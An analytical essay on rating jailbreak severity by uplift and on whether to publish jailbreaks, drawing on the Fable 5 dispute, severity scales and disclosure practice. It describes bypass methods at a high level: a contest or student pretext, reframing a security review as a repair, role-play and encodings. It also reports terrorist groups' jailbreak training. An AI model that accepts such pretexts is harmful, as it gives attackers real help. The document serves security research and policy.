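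XLab wrote its guide partly because no good exercises existed for the suffix attack, even though the paper on it was famous. An exercise that helps a beginner through the difficult steps will also help an attacker who is stuck on them. People also claim to be teaching when they want harmful help from a model or an expert, so a stated educational purpose is not enough reason to provide that help.

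An open course can safely explain how attacks work and let people practise with harmless goals on isolated models. Attacks that still work on deployed models belong in a course with the provider's permission and a few enrolled students whom the teacher knows. This separation also depends on keeping the restricted course's materials within that course. Portland State's exercises began in a university class, but anyone can now download them, including the one for building a file-encrypting program.

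## How much danger a jailbreak adds

The danger of Portland State's file-encrypting exercise depends on what the people who download it could already do. A criminal who can buy ready-made ransomware gains little from a crude version, while someone with no other source gains more. This gain, called uplift, is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and information allow. Uplift is the best single guide to a jailbreak's severity, but people often judge severity by how shocking the output looks or how often the attack succeeds.

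A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain bomb-making adds almost no danger if the same explanation is in any large library, even if the chatbot's menacing voice makes for a memorable slide. A dull list of line numbers from a computer program could be far more dangerous if it points to a flaw that nobody else has found.

The attack success rate is useful for comparing how well models resist attack, but it gives an answer that is common knowledge the same weight as a new and dangerous one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, counts successes over 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. By that count, an attack that drew out 200 answers anyone could find with a search engine would look much more serious than one that revealed a single unknown flaw in banking software.

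Even a severity score can leave out uplift. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that collects jailbreaks from researchers, describes a score from 0 to 10. The score is based on the share of developers affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), how well the jailbreak carries over to other subjects (30%) and how dangerous the output is (30%). None of these factors accounts for what people can get elsewhere, so a jailbreak could score 10 for producing instructions from a public textbook.

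### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale based on uplift. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

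- **Capability gain** is uplift: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works for. One that works for a single software flaw scores 0.
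- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once they know how it's done.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted person is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns skill in breaking into computers, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that takes hours of delicate prompting but finds flaws that professionals miss would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker still needs the expert judgement that the model was meant to replace. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, an expert has to sort them.

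The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but can never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single severe output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known flaws.

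Adding makes sense if each point on an axis multiplies the danger by some factor, because adding points then amounts to multiplying risks. But a product is zero whenever any factor is zero, and a sum may not be. The rule about zero capability gain fixes this for the most important axis, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak with a small gain from getting a high total by being broad, easy and public.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the draft's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of cyberattack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

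### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021, and companies worldwide had to hurry to fix it.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw. The first version is set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is high because the attacker gets a way into servers everywhere that defenders don't know to close. The jailbreak might score nothing for breadth if this is the only flaw it helps the model find. The assessor could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

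In the second version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and uses it to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker could have found it without the model. The capability gain is therefore 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both versions.

AI models are among those tools, so a new release can lower the rating of a jailbreak on someone else's model. In June 2026, a jailbreak that unlocked the full hacking ability of Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, would have given an attacker something no public model offered. By the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* had reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. Anthropic ran that comparison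 and competes with GLM's developer, though a US government test centre had reached a similar view. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power, so it isn't a free alternative for everyone.

If the comparison is right, a full jailbreak of Mythos adds less danger than it used to. This makes nobody safer, because an attacker can use GLM-5.3 instead. A developer can conclude from a low rating that fixing this jailbreak will do little good by itself, but the rating doesn't show that the ability is harmless.

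Uplift can also rise, because a prompt that got clumsy advice from a weak model will get better advice if it still works on a stronger one. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. A severity rating therefore needs to include a date and the name of the model.

### Two other scales

A few days earlier, in June, CNAS had published its four questions for officials as axes called universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The November draft from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, looks much like Anthropic's. The table matches the axes of the three proposals by the question each one covers.

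| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak add to existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks does it work for? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
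| Does it last through long conversations and multi-step work? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

It also helps to consider a jailbreak's depth, because one that works for a single question and answer may fail when the model has to carry out a long task on its own, and serious cyberattacks take many steps. In an example CNAS takes from Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to tasks in which the model takes a series of actions.

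CNAS's diffusion axis also ranks an openly published prompt as more widely spread than an openly published technique, since anyone can paste a prompt. Anthropic's draft can capture the same difference, but across two axes. Publishing either one makes the technique public, and publishing the prompt also makes the technique easier to use.

The Forum scores each axis from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware, its main change is that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. This keeps a jailbreak that adds little from scoring high just because it is broad, easy and public. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, but criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak earns a higher score only if the resulting attack is better than the one for sale. Ordinary policies and security ratings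 should still cover a jailbreak that scores zero.

The Forum is taking comments on its draft scale until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari reports that the draft, like Anthropic's scale, covers only cybersecurity safeguards. Neither can rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. For such weapons, finding out what an attacker could already do is harder than running a scanner.

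### The Fable 5 dispute

None of these scales existed in early June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Within days, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards.

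According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a government letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, ordering the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. CNAS says this was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had set a program to query Fable 5 once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 pm.

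The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### What each side had seen

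The government's public case rested mostly on who had reported the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and officials acted after Anthropic failed to immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. The officials had at least Amazon's findings, but Anthropic says their letter gave no details of the security concern.

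On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had watched a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It called the flaws shown in the demonstration minor, already known, and easy for other public models to find. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

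Anthropic then showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and said that Anthropic was not paying her. Her account, which Willison quotes, is the fullest public description of the test. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and thought that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing software.

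Amazon's "exploit" and Moussouris's "test script" may well be the same thing. The most direct way to check a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. A defender and an attacker can both use such a script, so the danger the jailbreak adds depends on whether either of them needed Fable 5 to get it.

Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks. It reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it listed, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It concluded that the jailbreak had only reached the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. On this account, the jailbreak added almost no capability and would rate CJS-0 or close to it.

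This is the right kind of evidence, but the known and planted flaws may be so easy that every model finds them. The jailbreak added nothing on this code, but it might have added something on code with flaws that only Mythos could find. A better test would compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos and with the weaker models on such code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described a test of this kind.

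The government's test centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This judgement is about how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak in general, and the public heard it from the company whose safeguards were examined.

### Judging severity on private evidence

Outsiders had to choose whom to believe. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Axios, in an article that Willison called the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" so far, traced the order partly to clashing personalities. One anonymous source suggested that a change of attitude from Anthropic might resolve the matter. People look to motives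 when they can't examine the evidence, and the motives may have mattered here, but they can't establish whether the jailbreak helped an attacker.

The secrecy also did practical harm. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model before the company and the government had reviewed the evidence together. If the jailbreak was trivial, a day of tests on other models might have shown that, and if it was serious, Anthropic needed the details to fix it.

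CNAS recommends a standing process for such cases. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, test it on models from across the industry, and decide what the public can safely learn. Officials would then match the response to the severity, from a simple repair to restricting access to verified users to withdrawing the model. Testing many models is the most valuable step because it measures uplift directly, and officials could publish the comparison without revealing the prompt.

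### Pliny's claims

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, he said he used disguised text and fictional stories, among other methods. Anthropic's timeline attributes the government's order to the Amazon report and doesn't mention him.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, he had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst misuse run separately, so persuading the model doesn't turn them off. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past those core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

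Much of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Trained refusal is a safeguard too, so a prompt that defeats it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Pliny could be right about that while Anthropic was right that the important protections had held. Anthropic's definition also requires a jailbreak to provide uplift, which conflicts with its own scale, where one level is for jailbreaks that provide none.

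Independent tests offer some support for Anthropic on the larger point. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study by Timm and colleagues, estimates that any universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would cost more than $14,000, since the researchers found none for less. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area cost $24. But the attacks were static, whereas a person such as Pliny can adapt, and the result doesn't show what was in the answers he got. Judging how much danger those answers added would require comparing them with what a search engine or a weaker model provides.

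### Who sets the scale

Anthropic has an interest in how people define severity. It had just lost its main product for almost three weeks over a finding that its scale would rate near the bottom. It drafted the scale with partners that include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which sell AI models or access to them.

The rule that an assessor can raise a level but not lower it guards against some of this bias. It doesn't protect the capability-gain score, where a single judgement of zero ends the assessment. That judgement depends on which tools count as existing ones. A developer could make the gain look smaller by comparing its jailbroken model with the strongest rival on the market, or with a rival that someone has also jailbroken. Similarly, a company can keep a jailbreak's discoverability score low by persuading the finder to keep quiet.

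Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that a neutral body own it, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, so he has an interest too. The scale has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, but this only partly addresses his objection, because AI companies founded the Forum and belong to it. Tom's Hardware calls the two drafts "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second.

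Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for ignoring where a model is used. A jailbreak would get the same score on a customer-service chatbot, where it is a nuisance, as on a model that controls a company's servers, where it is an emergency. Software security has had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity worked no better than picking them at random. US federal agencies have since stopped using CVSS to set their repair deadlines. A jailbreak score could fail in the same way if officials base decisions on it alone.

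### Which jailbreaks a teacher can show

For a teacher, the most useful part of these scales is the rule about zero capability gain. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, showing it to a class can't do much harm, even if everyone copies it down. But, as with the soup recipe, the teacher has to judge the prompt by the most dangerous request it works for, not the one on the slide.

A jailbreak is usually safe to show if it is already widely known and no longer works on any deployed model. CNAS illustrates its briefing with one from ChatGPT's early days, which worked for almost any request at the time. Anyone can find that prompt, so showing it on another slide gives almost no one new access to it.

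A patch from one developer is a weaker assurance. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, protects Fable 5 but not other companies' models. The Amazon case would still make a good lesson. A class could discuss why a model might refuse to look for flaws in a program but agree to repair them. Students wouldn't gain a new ability, because, according to Anthropic's evidence, other models do the same work without a jailbreak.

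Publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe if it still works and gives real uplift. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while its finder keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it appears in a public lecture. A presenter should therefore rate a jailbreak as it will be after the talk, when the slides are online. That rating will often be a reason to describe the technique but withhold the prompt, in line with CNAS's distinction, although withholding the prompt helps little with an attack as simple as many-shot jailbreaking.

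Presenting a jailbreak prompt that is already public can still add danger. Perhaps only a few dozen people have seen it on an obscure forum, and a clear lecture could bring it to thousands. The prompt's discoverability score wouldn't reflect this increase, because it is already at the maximum.

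## The arguments for and against publishing jailbreak techniques

Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually know that attackers may read it too. They publish because they expect the benefits to be greater, and their argument generally goes like this:

1. Defenders learn something that they can act on.
2. Attackers would have found the technique anyway, or they gain little from it.
3. So publication prevents more harm than it adds.

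The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because defenders might learn enough to stop one attack while attackers learn enough to carry out two. A researcher therefore has to estimate how much each side gains. Shevlane and Dafoe call the result the offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge. They count only harm from misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny of what laboratories do. A paper that slightly increases misuse could still be worth publishing for those reasons.

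### What defenders gain

To estimate the benefit to defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the weakness, whether defenders can use the new information, and how many more people will work on a solution. They also ask whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

A company can easily distribute a fix for a hosted model, because it changes its own copy and every user gets the new version. Whether an effective fix exists is more controversial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong approach to jailbreaks, since fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a company can train a classifier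 to catch one kind of attack fairly quickly, but nobody knows how to make a model recognise a harmful request in every possible form. The quick fix matters more to someone deciding whether to publish, because it determines how long the published attack will work.

A developer could also learn all of this from a private message, so only what publication adds to a private report counts in its favour. Publication can reach academics who work on defences and developers the researcher didn't think to contact. It can also let customers and officials know to stop relying on a safeguard that fails. Finally, it can put pressure on a company that ignores private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some people publish flaws for this reason, and others for attention or revenge.

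Most of these benefits don't require a working prompt. A customer choosing a chatbot needs to know that its safeguards fail, and a journalist can put pressure on a company by citing an independently confirmed success rate. The academics have the strongest reason to see the prompt itself, since they need realistic examples to test a defence, but researchers can give it to them privately.

### What attackers gain

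An attacker can learn a technique without the researcher's help by discovering it, getting it from another attacker, or reading about it in another researcher's paper.

The argument that attackers would have found a jailbreak anyway is least convincing for the best-protected models. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with few resources, so a determined attacker hardly needs a paper about either model. They found none for Claude Fable 5, so a working jailbreak for that model would give most attackers something they couldn't have found themselves. Jailbreaks of the best-protected models also attract the most attention.

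Researchers often add that if they don't publish, another group soon will. Anthropic has used a version of this argument, as have Zou and colleagues. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it, because every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. They think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

This rule can delay defenders without doing much to stop attackers. If a researcher withholds a prompt that another group publishes a month later, attackers get it soon anyway and defenders have lost a month. But researchers seldom know that this will happen, and if everyone withheld working prompts, developers would have more time to respond. The rule is less convincing for material that is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, because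 small additions accumulate across a field. But if thousands of people have already copied a prompt, a researcher who ignores that will overestimate the harm of printing it again.

The two premises also tend to undermine each other. If any dedicated attacker could find the technique, the developer probably could too, since it has more staff and full access to its own model. The developer would then learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that large technology companies are often the defenders best able to make a discovery themselves.

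Supporters of publication can reply that a developer has to find every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Language models have many hidden weaknesses, so even a well-staffed company benefits from learning about a particular one. But when there are so many, fixing one also does less to stop an attacker, who can use another.

Publishing a defence alongside the attack helps defenders, though it can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers built in 2019 to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker could use a published jailbreak classifier in the same way, by testing prompts against it until one passed.

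### Lessons from software security

Much of the case for publishing jailbreaks comes from computer security, where people argued for years about how to disclose software flaws. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish every detail, so that customers could protect themselves and companies couldn't ignore the problem. They dismissed the alternative as "security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Their opponents thought that full disclosure helped criminals exploit the flaws. Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a "hard-won compromise". The finder tells the company first and publishes later.

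AI researchers took up these arguments in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticized the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

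Shevlane and Dafoe warn against copying the norms for disclosing software flaws. Openness suits those flaws because patches are usually quick and complete, but the harms from other kinds of knowledge may have no such remedy. For example, a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make nuclear weapons but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Calling a jailbreak an information hazard doesn't settle whether the risk of publishing it outweighs the benefits.

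In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". However, they wrote mostly about AI that imitates people. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No software update can change people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices. A jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a software flaw, because one company can change the model for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion therefore applies less to hosted models than to open-weight ones.

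Disclosure has become riskier even in software. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a report in which Google warned that AI agents can compare a program before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and write and test an attack on it. This endangers users who are slow to install the update. Hosted AI models don't have this particular problem, because no user is left with the old version and outsiders can't examine the change.

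### Papers that teach defenders nothing

Many jailbreak papers may not give defenders anything to act on. In a 2025 ICLR Blogposts post, the researcher Javier Rando argued that most of them look the same. Researchers already know that role-play and encodings, which rewrite a request in some kind of code, can get past a model's refusals. A paper that reports a 5% improvement from another fictional scenario, or shows that a small change to an old attack defeats the latest patch, exploits a weakness they already know about.

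Rando says researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Those who do should attack a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, using requests that the developer's policy forbids. If the developer never trained the model to refuse a request, an answer to it is not evidence that a safeguard failed. Researchers can also look for weaknesses in newer systems, such as agents and models that accept images as well as text.

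Rando also discussed replies from colleagues. One was that researchers judge their own work poorly, so reviewers should help decide what matters. He agreed, but still thought it useful for researchers to ask themselves the question. Another was that minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepted this too, but thought the same people could usually learn as much from a more promising problem.

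Other colleagues pointed out that models are becoming harder to break. Rando attributed most of this progress to closed systems with many components, and noted that people had still broken all of them in some way. He added that closed systems make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone is solving the underlying problem.

There is also a case for running old attacks on new models, since this shows customers whether a developer has dealt with a known weakness. Timm and colleagues did this with 67 existing techniques. But such a study doesn't need a new attack, and researchers can publish the success rates without the prompts.

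Rando's complaint was about wasted effort, but it also bears on the argument over misuse. The security case for publishing is that better protection justifies some added risk, so a paper that teaches defenders nothing can't justify even a small risk. Its authors can't defend it by saying that attackers gain little, because defenders gain even less. For example, developers already know that they have to defend against role-play attacks, but the wording of a new version may get past filters that recognise the old one. If the authors have learned something about why the attack works, they can explain it and leave out the wording.

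### Evidence of misuse

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used Gemini. Google's analysts found only a handful of attempts to use public jailbreak prompts. The attackers pasted in a prompt and added a request at the end, such as one for ransomware, and Gemini refused. One group tried more than one public prompt to get a program that floods websites with traffic, then abandoned the session.

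This suggests that copying a public prompt often doesn't work, at least on a model whose developer can see the same prompt and block it. But Google was reporting on its own product, and it could count only the attempts it noticed, while a successful, well-disguised jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation.

Attackers have had more success with simple lies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini refused at first, but gave the group useful information after it claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest. The group then used the same excuse for other requests. An Iranian group pretended to be students working on a university project. Attackers can think of these excuses without reading a research paper, which supports the view that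 they would find the simplest techniques even if researchers didn't publish them.

The Iranian group also mistakenly gave Gemini an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled its malware while asking for help with a script, and Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't risk revealing such information to the model's developer.

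People can also buy access to a jailbroken model without learning any technique. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals sell services such as Xanthorox, which they advertise as an independent AI model but run on jailbroken commercial ones. One skilled person's discovery can therefore serve many unskilled customers. As of February, Google had not seen government-backed hackers gain any breakthrough ability from AI. The May edition reports the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google did not think they had used Gemini, and did not say whether they had needed a jailbreak.

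Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, ISIS has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders in Nigeria to get past safety filters. Both Boko Haram factions have set up units that specialise in AI.

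Juelich's interviewees described methods including jailbreaking, deceptive prompting and using several accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects and used the answers to plan attacks and design explosive devices. But HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the group's use of AI has so far involved only conventional weapons.

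Organised training in jailbreaking is more worrying than experiments by a few curious individuals, because it can spread a technique to people who could never have devised it. However, the evidence comes from the recollections of former Boko Haram members, who may not know which answers required a jailbreak. ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. If models often answer such requests without a jailbreak, jailbreaking explains only part of what the group learned from them.

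None of these reports traces an attack to an academic paper. The public jailbreak that Google showed as an example came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the coverage of Boko Haram doesn't reveal where the trainers got their techniques. An academic paper could still have been the original source, since someone could turn its idea into a prompt on GitHub and a trainer could copy the prompt without knowing about the paper. Developers could investigate by searching their records for the wording of published attacks and checking whether malicious users began to use it only after the paper came out. They could also look for the same mechanism in different words, though it would be harder to show where an attacker got the idea.

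### A worked example

Publishing a jailbreak can prevent more misuse than it causes if it leads the developer to block the jailbreak much sooner. Suppose a few attackers use a jailbreak for a hosted model to get seriously harmful help twice a month. If nobody publishes or reports it, the developer will take a year to discover and block it, and there will be 24 misuses. If researchers publish the full prompt, more attackers will use it and misuse will rise to 30 times a month, but the developer will block it in half a month, after 15 misuses, nine fewer than without publication.

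The total is the monthly rate times the number of months, so publication helps only if it shortens the time by a larger factor than it raises the rate. In this case, the time is 24 times shorter and the rate is 15 times higher.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If the developer took a month to block the prompt, there would be 30 misuses, compared with 24 without publication. Altered versions of the prompt could also still work after the fix. If they led to one misuse a month for the rest of the year, the original total of 15 would rise to 26.5, which is also more than without publication.

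Publishing the prompt also looks better when compared with silence than when compared with private disclosure. If the researchers had told only the developer, and it had blocked the jailbreak within a month, there would have been two misuses, 13 fewer than with immediate publication.

The table extends the example to an open-weight model and to a paper that explains only the mechanism. It assumes that fewer attackers can rebuild the jailbreak from the mechanism, so misuse rises only to five cases a month. It also assumes that the developer needs a full month to fix the model, because it has to rebuild the attack too. Nobody can fix the open-weight copies already in use, so misuse of those continues all year.

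| What the researchers publish | Misuses of the hosted model in a year | Misuses of the open-weight model in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 12 = 24 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| The mechanism only | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 12 = 60 |
| The full prompt | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 30 × 12 = 360 |

For the hosted model, publishing only the mechanism prevents 19 misuses, about twice as many as publishing the full prompt. For the open-weight model, publishing only the mechanism adds 36 misuses, and publishing the full prompt adds 336. Publishing could still be worthwhile if it prevented at least as many misuses elsewhere, for example by helping developers protect their next models. That is plausible for 36 misuses but much less so for 336, especially as the researchers could send the prompt to those developers privately.

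These figures hold only if people who use the published jailbreak had no other way to get the same help. With an open-weight model they often have one, since they can try unlimited prompts unnoticed or retrain the model to stop refusing. If nine out of ten of the additional misuses would have happened anyway, publishing the full prompt would add about 34 misuses instead of 336, and publishing the mechanism would add about four instead of 36. That would make publication much easier to defend, but the researchers would still need to show some benefit to weigh against the remaining harm.

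The same adjustment also reduces the benefit of publication for hosted models. If attackers can easily switch to another jailbreak, blocking this one achieves little, so publishing the full prompt prevents about one misuse instead of nine. Researchers who argue that attackers already have plenty of jailbreaks should expect publication to do less good as well as less harm.

Publishing only the mechanism works well in the example because most attackers can't rebuild the prompt from it. For an attack as simple as many-shot jailbreaking, most attackers probably could, and so could the developer, so publishing the mechanism would have nearly the same results as publishing the full prompt.

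If defenders learn nothing new from a paper, publishing it can't shorten the time to a fix. Even if the paper's new wording raised misuse of the hosted model only from 2 to 2.1 times a month, publication would add 1.2 misuses over the year without preventing any.

The example also counts every misuse equally, although help with a phishing email is far less dangerous than help with a pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe note that greater potential harm increases both the benefits and the harms of publication. It also makes mistakes more serious. In this example, publishing the full prompt does more harm than silence if the fix takes longer than about 24 days, and researchers can rarely predict a company's response time to within a week or two.

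## Reporting a jailbreak before publishing it

In the worked example, telling only the developer led to two misuses, compared with 15 when the researchers published the full prompt at once. The example assumed that the developer had a way to receive the report and fixed the problem within a month. Software companies routinely handle such reports through coordinated disclosure, but AI companies have adopted only parts of it.

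### How coordinated disclosure works in software

A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions of the program have it.
3. Both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maker works on a repair.
4. The maker releases the fix and users install it.
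5. The maker or the finder publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, tells users what to install and usually credits the finder.

The embargo works best with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If a maker releases a fix on day 47, for example, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes anyway. It gives this warning in its first report to the maker (Google Project Zero, 2019), so the maker knows it can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring it.

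If the finder can't reach the maker, or the flaw affects many companies' products, a neutral coordinator can notify everyone involved, pass messages between them, and set a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It can't force a company to repair anything, but it can publish an advisory without the company's cooperation.

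### Two jailbreaks that went through CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified developers of two jailbreaks before publishing its advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Each jailbreak worked on products from many companies with almost the same wording. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the advisory on 25 April, which gave the first five developers 50 days' notice and X only 17.

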